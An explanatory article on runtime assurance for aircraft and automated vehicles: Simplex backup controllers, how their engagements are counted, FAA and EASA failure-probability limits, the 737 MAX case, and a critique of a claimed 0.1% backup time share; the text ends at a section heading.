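# How often a backup controller may take over in aircraft and automated vehicles, and how regulators set failure limits

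## What a backup controller does and how its use is counted

Runtime assurance is a way to operate a machine whose main controller hasn't been fully proven safe. The main controller runs most of the time while a monitor checks its behavior, and a simpler, better-tested controller is ready to take over when danger approaches. Engineers use runtime assurance mainly for aircraft, road vehicles and robots whose control software is too complex to certify in the traditional way, which requires showing before operation that every component meets its safety objectives. A neural network that steers a drone is a typical case, because it may fly very well, but engineers usually can't prove from its inner workings that it will never fly into a hill.

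The primary controller normally drives the vehicle or flies the aircraft, and the backup controller is held in reserve. A monitor decides when command passes from the primary to the backup, and each such takeover is called an engagement. People who argue about the safety of these machines often quote how much the backup is used. One figure they quote is that in aviation the backup may be in command for about 0.1% of flight time. Whether that is a lot depends on what was counted, which in turn depends on how the handover works.

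The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s is a well-known backup controller whose primary controller is the human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

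### One cycle, step by step

Much of the literature starts from the Simplex architecture, which *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Simplex pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a verified one and puts a verified decision module between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) still proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models.

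The standards body ASTM International turned the same idea into an aviation standard, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which its committee wrote with unmanned aircraft in mind. The standard describes the same parts under other names and adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use it.

When a car is heading for a wall, the primary and backup controllers both compute a command in each control cycle, which a real system repeats many times a second. On the drone in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, the two receive the same sensor data and work in parallel, so the backup's command is ready before it is needed. The monitor then predicts where the primary's command would put the car one step later and checks whether the backup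 could still keep the car from hitting the wall from there.

That check is stricter than asking whether the car has hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has broken no rule yet, although the crash is already inevitable. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the backup can go on satisfying it. For a car at speed *v* with maximum braking *a*, the smaller set contains every distance *d* from the wall with

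*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*.

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 40 metres. If the primary's next command would take the car outside the set, the switch discards that command and sends the backup's instead, and the car brakes.

This calculation is easy for a car, but nobody can write down the safe set in advance for an aircraft over mountains. The monitor instead simulates the escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and checks whether the path stays clear. Auto GCAS does this by comparing the predicted escape path with a digital map of the terrain.

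ASTM F3269-21 draws two lines around the machine. The outer line marks the predefined bounds, the limits within which the aircraft is safe. The inner line is the trigger threshold, and crossing it brings in the backup. A flight can then go four ways:

- The aircraft never reaches the inner line and the primary keeps command throughout.
- It crosses the inner line, the backup brings it back, and the primary resumes.
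- It crosses the inner line and stays between the two lines, safe, with the backup still in command.
- It crosses the outer line as well, which the standard defines as a failure of the whole system.

Designers choose how control returns to the primary controller, and their choice greatly affects any count of backup use. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which hand back control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition such as a fixed time or a human's approval. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Without such a delay, a machine near the threshold can switch rapidly between controllers, a fault engineers call chattering. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) addresses chattering with a dwell time, a period under the backup long enough for the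 vehicle to become stable before the primary returns. The 2017 edition of the ASTM practice, whose wording is preserved in the comparison text *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also allowed for "terminal" recoveries, in which the backup keeps control until the flight is over.

### What must be true for the scheme to work

Slagel, White and colleagues state in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* that an untrusted controller is acceptable if the monitor detects trouble early enough for the backup to correct it and the backup is trustworthy. Both conditions are hard to meet.

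Take time first. Slagel and colleagues model a drone that meets another head-on and escapes by moving sideways. Suppose the two must stay a distance *D* apart, each flies at up to *V*, the backup accelerates sideways at *A*, and the monitor checks the situation every *τ* seconds. Moving aside takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, during which the gap can close at twice *V*. The monitor must therefore switch while the gap is still larger than

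*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

With invented values of 50 metres, 20 metres per second and 4 metres per second squared, the formula gives 250 metres for a monitor that checks continuously and 290 metres for one that checks once a second. A slower monitor has to act earlier, so it interrupts the primary more often. Checking is only one of the delays, and ASTM F3269-21 requires the designer to account for all of them, from sensor input through detection, selection and switching to the end of the recovery.

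The backup must also be able to recover from every state in which the monitor might call it. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, ask for verification that the backup is safe "from any viable system state" once the monitor has invoked it. Designers usually meet this requirement by proving the backup safe in advance, which is one reason to keep it simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work because the backup only has to suggest escape paths. The monitor accepts those it can confirm as safe, and if a new suggestion fails, the machine follows the last confirmed path. Mehmood and colleagues used the method to prevent collisions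 in simulated groups of F-16s under neural-network control, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checker and its model of how the aircraft flies, rather than on the backup.

Shared faults are harder to rule out because they don't appear in a diagram of the controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that if all the software runs on one operating system, a fault there that crashes the backup or the decision module removes the protection. *S3A* describes moving both onto a separate processor to address this. More generally, Brat and Pai say that conditions that disable the primary must not disable the monitor or the backup. Sensors are another weak point, since a separate computer doesn't help if it reads the same wrong altitude. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that a failed navigation unit could make the system roll the jet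 upside down and pull it into the ground, so they required the system not to start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This avoids a harmful engagement but leaves the jet temporarily unprotected.

The two aviation documents differ on how far a good backup can make up for a weak primary controller. ASTM F3269-21 offers runtime assurance as an alternative to traditional assurance of the primary, but advises designers not to use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai go further and keep the full assurance requirements on the primary, because the safety case has to cover the combined system and the parts can interact in hazardous ways. Their position looks safer, because the backup might fail each time it engages, and a bad primary makes it engage more often.

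Monitors can also miss a real danger, which can destroy the aircraft, or raise a false alarm, which interrupts a safe flight. The harm from a false alarm depends on the machine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot in the Auto GCAS studies thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. Under ASTM F3269-21, the designer chooses the acceptable false alarm rate and writes it into the aircraft's specification. So the same primary controller, in the same weather, can have many engagements or few depending on the monitor's threshold.

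### Filters, human backups and the option of stopping

In a Simplex design, the backup takes over completely. A safety filter changes the primary's command only as much as safety requires, so it leaves a safe command unchanged. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a system of this kind on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's on a scale from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup). They report that over five flights it kept the aircraft within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, even when pilots tried to exceed those limits.

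Researchers disagree about which approach is smoother or easier to approve. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching, and say that optimisation-based filters remove it but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters, finds blended control hard to certify formally, and favours Simplex for machines with limited computing power. Backup use is easier to count with switching, which leaves a clear record of when the backup took command. A blend that stays at 0.2 for a minute can be counted only if somebody has first decided what level qualifies as an engagement.

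Humans complicate the count too. ASTM F3269-21 lets a human fill the role of either the primary or the backup. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot is a backup, and so is the safety driver at the wheel of a test car. The safety driver is often the monitor as well, so the threshold for taking over depends on one person's judgement, which varies with their nerves and attention. Engineers can test a machine backup exhaustively if it is simple enough, but they can't do this with a person. The 2017 ASTM text also adds human response time to the delays a design must allow for. A remote assistant gives an automated vehicle advice or confirmation from a distance, without necessarily steering it. If the vehicle's software stays in command throughout, this help is not an engagement in the sense used here.

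The backup's task depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles, and aircraft that can take off vertically, can come to rest in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and needs something like a safe circle to fly. A car's backup may need only a few seconds to bring the car to a standstill in a stable end state, which road regulators call a minimal risk condition. An aeroplane's backup may have to keep flying, and may have to land if the primary has failed permanently. Stopping a car is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing, but it usually ends the backup's engagement quickly.

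### Three measures of use

Engagement frequency is the number of engagements per hour or per mile of operation. Time share is the fraction of operating time during which the backup is in command. It equals the engagement frequency per hour multiplied by the mean engagement duration in hours. Failure on demand is the probability that an engagement ends in an accident because the backup fails. Brat and Pai set a similar requirement, that runtime assurance be ready for service "on demand", but they give no probability.

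Here is an invented log of ten one-hour flights by a small fleet of survey drones. The table omits the six flights that had no engagements.

| Flight | Why the monitor called the backup | Backup in command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Primary descended towards a ridge | 5 seconds | Recovered |
| 5 | False alarm from a faulty reading | 4 seconds | Recovered |
| 6 | Primary drifted towards the edge of its airspace | 6 seconds | Recovered |
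| 9 | Primary flew towards a mast | 21 seconds | Backup turned too slowly and the drone hit the mast |

Four engagements in ten hours is an engagement frequency of 0.4 per hour. The backup was in command for 36 of 36,000 seconds, a time share of 0.1%. One of the four engagements ended in an accident, so the observed rate of failure on demand is 25%, although four events are far too few to estimate the true rate well. It would be accurate to describe this fleet either as one whose backup flies 0.1% of the time or as one that had a crash in ten hours of flying.

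The three measures can change independently. If the backup on flight 6 had circled for half an hour until an operator released it, the time share would rise to about 5%, but the frequency and the number of failures would stay the same. A single engagement of 36 seconds, in place of the original ones, would keep the time share at 0.1% but cut the frequency to a quarter. If the false alarm is left out because the backup had nothing to do, the observed failure on demand rises to one in three. A drone that hit a hill because the monitor detected nothing would not add to any of the three measures.

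A metric can measure time even when its name suggests a count of events. Hobbs and colleagues' "RTA activations" metric records the seconds or time steps for which a recovery is in control, so it is close to time share. The 2017 ASTM text concerns events instead, and treats repeated calls on the backup within one mission as a possible sign that the primary is performing badly.

### Powers of ten, hours and miles

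Safety engineers write small rates as powers of ten. A rate of 10⁻³ per hour means one event in a thousand hours on average, and 10⁻⁵ means one in a hundred thousand. Hobbs and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per hour as the level for events that commercial aviation calls "extremely improbable". At that rate, one aircraft flying nonstop would have one such event about every 114,000 years on average. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate three million hours annually and average one such event about every 333 years.

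A time share has no units, while an engagement frequency is measured per hour. The 0.1% time share in the drone log is also 10⁻³, but it means 3.6 seconds of backup control in an average hour. An engagement frequency of 10⁻³ per hour would mean one engagement in a thousand hours, and those drones had 400 in that time.

Engagement rates for road vehicles are usually per mile. Multiplying the rate by the average speed in miles per hour gives the rate per hour. One engagement per 10,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour is 0.0025 per hour, or one in 400 hours. At 65 miles per hour, the same per-mile rate is 0.0065 per hour, or one in about 154 hours. The average speed has to cover the same hours as the hourly rate, including time spent at red lights if the vehicle was operating then. Calculating the share of time the backup controller is in control also requires the mean duration of an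 engagement, which a per-mile rate does not include.

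## How aviation regulators set failure limits

Regulators of large passenger aircraft set a separate limit for each harmful effect that equipment failures could have, with stricter limits for worse effects. A failure that gives the pilots slightly more work may happen fairly often, but one that would destroy the aircraft must be so rare that nobody expects it in the whole service life of that aircraft type. These limits apply to the chance of a harmful effect per hour of flight, not to how often a backup takes over or how long it stays in control.

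The US rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS 25.1309. The US rule describes the limits in words. The numbers are in the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA says the terms in its guidance match those in EASA's.

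### Listing the failures and grading them

A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers go through everything the aircraft has to do, such as steering, braking and keeping the cabin pressurised, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Each resulting effect on the aircraft and the people aboard is called a failure condition. They do this early, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. They also have to consider combinations of failures, because two that are minor separately can be hazardous together.

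They then put each failure condition into one of five classes, and the class determines how likely it may be.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly with injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
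| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA accepts a calculated result up to twice the limit for major conditions and up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic ones, because data on component failures are rarely precise. The manufacturer doesn't have to do any calculations for minor conditions.

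The boundaries between classes are less exact than the numbers attached to them. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative", and it left the "small number" of injuries in the hazardous class undefined. When it proposed its latest revision of the rule, it included a note that a small number of deaths meant one, but it dropped the note after manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final text of that revision, explains that manufacturers have interpreted "small number" differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people aboard and fleet size, and may continue to do so. Their interpretation can change the permitted probability of a failure condition by a factor of a hundred.

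### Dividing the limit among components

The limits are averages over a typical flight. Engineers estimate the probability that a failure condition occurs on such a flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. Dividing by the flight's length could make a danger that exists only during landing look smaller on a long flight, so the FAA requires engineers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, when a danger is confined to one phase.

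Suppose a fault would cause a crash in 5 of every billion landings, and the aircraft's average flight lasts ten hours. Averaged over the whole flight, the risk would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition. Under the FAA's method, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the limit.

To find out which components matter, engineers usually draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work downwards to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The FAA's guidance includes an example with seven such combinations and an average flight of 2.5 hours. In one of them, a component that fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and another that fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour both fail on the same flight:

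(2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 2.5) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight.

The probabilities of the seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is just inside the limit for catastrophic failures. A designer who wanted more margin could pick a more reliable component, add a redundant one, or have mechanics check a part more often.

Multiplying probabilities like this is only valid if the failures are independent. Two pumps that share a power supply can stop together, so the probability of losing both is close to that of losing the power supply. Manufacturers therefore have to look separately for common causes, including fire, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

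Engineers can sometimes also multiply by the probability that a system will be needed. The FAA lists values it will accept without further justification, such as 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment. Some of these values are much less settled than they look. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, which tells pilots that the wing is about to lose lift, the list includes both 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Using the second value instead of the first would make the same warning system look 2,500 times safer.

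For a simple, conventional design, the manufacturer may be able to show compliance through engineering judgement and a good service record. A complex system with hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions usually needs a detailed numerical analysis, supported where necessary by ground, flight or simulator tests. The FAA won't accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ by itself if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen.

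### Single failures and hidden failures

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, regardless of its probability, so a manufacturer can't comply just by calculating that a part will break only once in ten billion hours. The FAA also counts a set of failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. Having two flight computers therefore isn't enough to satisfy the rule if the same input would crash both.

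These limits don't apply to some failures, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing, which come under other rules. The FAA will also disregard a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable person would agree it won't happen, but it doesn't allow manufacturers to use probability calculations to make that case.

The principle that single failures should not prevent safe flight appeared in FAA guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), before it was added to the US rule. According to an unofficial copy on CustomsMobile, the previous rule required conditions preventing safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, and other conditions that reduced the capability of the aircraft or crew to be "improbable". The revision that took effect in September 2024 added the ban on such single failures and put hazardous conditions in a separate class.

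Its main purpose, though, was to deal with latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. Backups are especially prone to these. A standby pump can be broken for weeks without anyone noticing until the main pump fails. According to the FAA, the earlier rules didn't prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and just one more failure could cause an accident.

Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent (hidden) failures where practical and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden as short as possible. Stricter conditions apply when just two failures would cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding more protection is impractical and that, once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is remote, meaning about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. It must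 also keep the combined probability of the hidden failures below one in a thousand.

The total probability in the FAA's fault tree is within the limit of 10⁻⁹, but three of the seven failure combinations break the new conditions. In one, a component could be broken without anyone knowing for too much of the time. In the other two, once the hidden failure was present, the aircraft would depend on components that aren't reliable enough. Under the old calculation, a very reliable main system could compensate for a neglected backup, and the revision limits how much it can do so.

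Failure limits also apply to monitors. If a failure would be catastrophic when nobody notices it, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable. The FAA also treats loss of the warning alone as a major failure condition unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's history of the rule, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours.

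At first the British set no number for individual catastrophic failure conditions. But adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. That gives four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and Vertical presents the target of less than one per ten million as a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's version, the target was the share of the existing accident rate that the British blamed on systems. Both versions then divide the target by a hundred.

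The weakest part of this derivation is the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The number was chosen for convenience, and a modern aircraft, with much more software and many more connected systems, could have more. The limit also applies to each condition separately, so the total risk to an aircraft can be much higher. In the earlier example of a thousand-aircraft fleet, a given catastrophic condition occurred about once every 333 years. If each aircraft had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years. Most conditions on a real aircraft presumably occur less often than the limit allows, but the limit doesn't guarantee it.

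The FAA describes the numbers as aids to engineering judgement and says they aren't goals or expectations for accident rates.

### Fly-by-wire and the reliability of wings

The number mattered a great deal when computers began to take over flight control. In the mid-1970s NASA sponsored research on fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. It wanted to save fuel with aerodynamically unstable aircraft that would need a computer to keep them steady. If the computers failed, the pilot couldn't simply fly such an aircraft by hand.

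In the discussions that followed, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, the FAA first proposed that the flight control system should be as reliable as the wings. The FAA reasoned that wings don't fall off and the controls were just as essential to a safe flight, so the controls should never fail. The goal was reasonable, but engineers couldn't design to it because no finite amount of redundancy reduces the probability of failure to zero.

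In May 1974 the FAA told NASA in a one-page memo that it had accepted analyses that predicted a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing. It added that the failure of all channels of a fly-by-wire system on the same flight should be extremely improbable. The FAA issued its first advisory circular to give numbers for failure probabilities eight years later, so it was evidently using the figure before publishing it as general guidance.

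Once NASA had a target failure rate, it paid for two competing computers, Draper Lab's Fault Tolerant Multi-Processor and SRI International's Software-Implemented Fault Tolerance. Both used redundant hardware and could detect a faulty unit and reconfigure themselves in flight. The researchers tried to prove parts of the designs correct, injected faults and measured how the computers responded. They then put some of those measurements into mathematical models of reliability, because a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is too low to confirm by running the machine and waiting for failures.

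### Smaller aircraft and drones

Regulators set different failure limits for different kinds of aircraft. The FAA's separate guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, sorts them into classes and permits higher failure probabilities for the simplest ones, partly because they carry fewer people, so an accident does less harm. Strict limits can also make flying small aeroplanes more dangerous, because owners may fly without a useful safety device if certification makes it too expensive.

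Smaller aircraft don't always get a looser limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA planned to apply the full 10⁻⁹ limit to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft in its "Category Enhanced", which will carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft would be much smaller than an airliner, but neither their passengers nor the people below can do much to protect themselves.

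For drones, the danger is mostly to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Many regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which covers the planned operation as well as the machine. The operator assesses the risk on the ground from factors such as the drone's size and how many people it will fly over, then assesses how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. These two risks determine how much evidence of safety the operator has to provide. The same drone can therefore face light requirements over empty farmland and much heavier ones over a city. An operator who can't make the drone more reliable may be able to get approval by choosing a different route.

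### Why software gets a level

A manufacturer can estimate how often a metal part wears out by testing many copies or looking at service records. Software doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, it fails every time the triggering conditions occur and works correctly the rest of the time. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions arise, which engineers usually can't know for a mistake they haven't found. Installing the same program on three computers doesn't help, because all three have the same mistake.

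Manufacturers can test a very simple program exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that a complex system may have too many possible states to test or even list. It therefore lets manufacturers use development assurance, a disciplined process for reducing the number of mistakes. For software, the accepted guidelines are in DO-178C, a document from the standards organisation RTCA.

The level of development assurance depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. Levels range from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At higher levels, engineers have to trace the code to its requirements more carefully, test it more thoroughly and have more of the work checked by someone who didn't do it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these process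 requirements from the failure rates that engineers set per operating hour. A function can have both a rate for its hardware failures and an assurance level for mistakes in its design.

A level A process gives good reason to expect fewer software mistakes than a level C process, but it doesn't show how many remain or how often they will cause problems. Engineers therefore can't convert "level A" into a probability such as 10⁻⁹ and put it in a fault tree. As a result, an aircraft's calculated failure probability mostly covers hardware, while confidence in its software rests on the development process.

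Assurance levels also determine how much effort goes into each component when one monitors another. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complicated function it checks only has to meet level C. Industry practice also allows a level A primary controller with a level C backup, if the two are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the primary controller is a learned system, so that the backup has to meet the stricter one.

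### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer can get all of its calculations right and still build a dangerous aircraft if it misjudges what a failure would do. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, one into the Java Sea off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019. Both had an automatic system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air, and on both flights it pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.

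According to FLYING, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the surface that balances the aircraft keeps moving by itself. Boeing's safety assessments also assumed that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action, as Air101 (2019) reported from the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

In practice the pilots had much more to deal with. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), Senate testimony by a father whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, quotes the retired airline captain Chesley Sullenberger, who explained that the failed sensor also affected the airspeed and altitude displays. It falsely set off both the loud shaking of the control wheel that warns the aircraft is too slow and the loud clacking that warns it is too fast. Stumo said that during the six-minute flight the captain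 pulled on the controls until he was exhausted and had to ask the first officer for help.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's functional hazard assessments, and that Boeing had based those assumptions on FAA guidance. The guidance let manufacturers assume a pilot response but gave no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect that response. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between these assumptions and what the crews did.

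The expected pilot response can change the class of a failure condition. An unwanted nose-down command mainly creates extra work if the crew will certainly notice it and correct it within seconds, but it can destroy the aircraft if they may not. The permitted probability of a catastrophic condition is 10,000 times lower than that of a major one, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. The column in Communications of the ACM says that MCAS was declared non-safety-critical, and blames a system in which Boeing certified its own work. If Boeing had treated unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have justified relying on one sensor, even under the 1988 guidance. A more accurate estimate of how often the sensor failed would not have fixed this, because Boeing would still have compared it with the wrong limit.

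The pilots were the backup controller for MCAS, and Boeing's analysis in effect assumed that this backup always worked. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors. The FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that MCAS would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, Air101 reported.

The FAA also changed its guidance, partly because Congress had told it to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilot response times. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and consider what happens if they don't. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume the pilot will take the corrective action. This assumption is better supported than Boeing's,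 but the analysis still treats a human backup as either working or not working.

### What the accident record supports

The FAA has kept the values from the Concorde programme because, in its view, aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The column in Communications of the ACM points out that fly-by-wire systems had caused no deaths in more than a quarter of a century of operation worldwide. That count leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which the column discusses separately. The record is still impressive, given that a pilot can't fly without these computers.

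It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the limit of 10⁻⁹. Airlines also improved pilot training and maintenance over the same decades, and investigators kept finding the causes of accidents so that manufacturers could fix them. The FAA attributes the safety of aircraft systems to fail-safe design combined with numerical analysis and judgement. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole approach, including redundancy and the ban on single failures, but much weaker evidence that a new kind of machine would be safe just because its calculated failure rate met the limit.

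## The claim that a backup may fly 0.1% of the time

The claim is that aviation lets a backup controller be in command for about 0.1% of flight time, and that vehicles in early deployment may exceed that. The 0.1% figure has no known source in any regulation, standard or research paper. It could have begun as a remark in a talk or interview, or as an imprecise memory of some other limit. Unless a source turns up, it is a rule of thumb and should not be cited as a requirement for aircraft.

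A 0.1% limit would also be a strange rule, because it wouldn't distinguish many brief engagements from one long one. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year could spend three of them under its backup, either in 1,080 engagements of ten seconds each or in a single three-hour flight home with a broken primary controller. The table shows the average flying time per engagement if the backup flew exactly 0.1% of the time.

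| Length of each engagement | Average flying time per engagement |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours |

A fighter jet would be within the 0.1% limit if its backup took over for ten seconds every three hours to pull it away from the ground, though this would alarm its pilots. An airliner would exceed the limit if its computers dropped into a simpler mode for two hours once every 1,500 flight hours, even if the passengers never noticed.

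### What designers of backups aim for

If the 0.1% figure came from engineering practice, it would probably appear in the literature on runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues say that a runtime assurance system must keep the machine within its safety constraints and, as long as it does that, should keep the actual command as close as possible to the primary controller's. They suggest measuring closeness by the size of the difference between the two commands, or by adding up that difference over time.

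The second measure resembles time share because it grows for as long as the backup overrides the primary. Designs aim to keep it small, but there is no set limit they have to meet. Hobbs and colleagues also explain that if the assurance system is fully verified, the whole machine stays safe whatever primary controller it has. In theory, then, a drone could spend half its operating time under the backup and be as safe as one that never needed it. Real monitors and backups sometimes fail, so heavy use does affect safety, but the theory doesn't imply a limit on use.

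Designers want the backup to intervene rarely, mostly because interruptions make the machine less useful. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this requirement "nuisance freedom" and defines it qualitatively, as meaning that the AI's responses shouldn't be so excessive that they compromise the team's performance. It adds that what counts as a nuisance may differ between missions, so people should be able to adjust the settings. A single percentage wouldn't suit both a pilot practising low-level attacks, who comes close to the ground on purpose many times an hour, and a transport pilot, who has probably made a mistake if they come that close away from a runway.

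Researchers who work on the Simplex architecture also try to reduce unnecessary takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that the system falls back less often, but only for low-level control. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, the part of the machine that works out what is around it. Better perception could reduce takeovers because a car that correctly identifies a plastic bag doesn't need to brake for it.

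Fenn and colleagues come closer to a limit on time. In one of their aircraft designs, the complex function runs until it detects that its output is missing or wrong, then suspends itself and alerts the backup. They note that this design assumes "an acceptable level of availability" from the complex function. Availability is the fraction of time that a system can do its job, so a primary controller with 99.9% availability would leave its backup in command for the other 0.1%. Engineers often set availability targets as strings of nines, so the claim may be such a target restated as the backup's share of the time. This is only a guess, and Fenn and colleagues give no number for the acceptable level.

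They also do not say how good the backup has to be. It might perform as well as the primary, or it might have only a "limp home" capability, enough to end the flight safely. The tolerable amount of backup use depends heavily on which it is. If the two are equally good, an operator has little reason to care which is flying. If the backup can only limp home, every engagement cuts the flight short, and an airline that let it fly 0.1% of the time would turn back far too often. If each return took two hours, the airline would abandon a flight once every 2,000 flight hours, or three times every two days for a fleet that flies 3,000 hours a day.

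### Guaranteed safe AI

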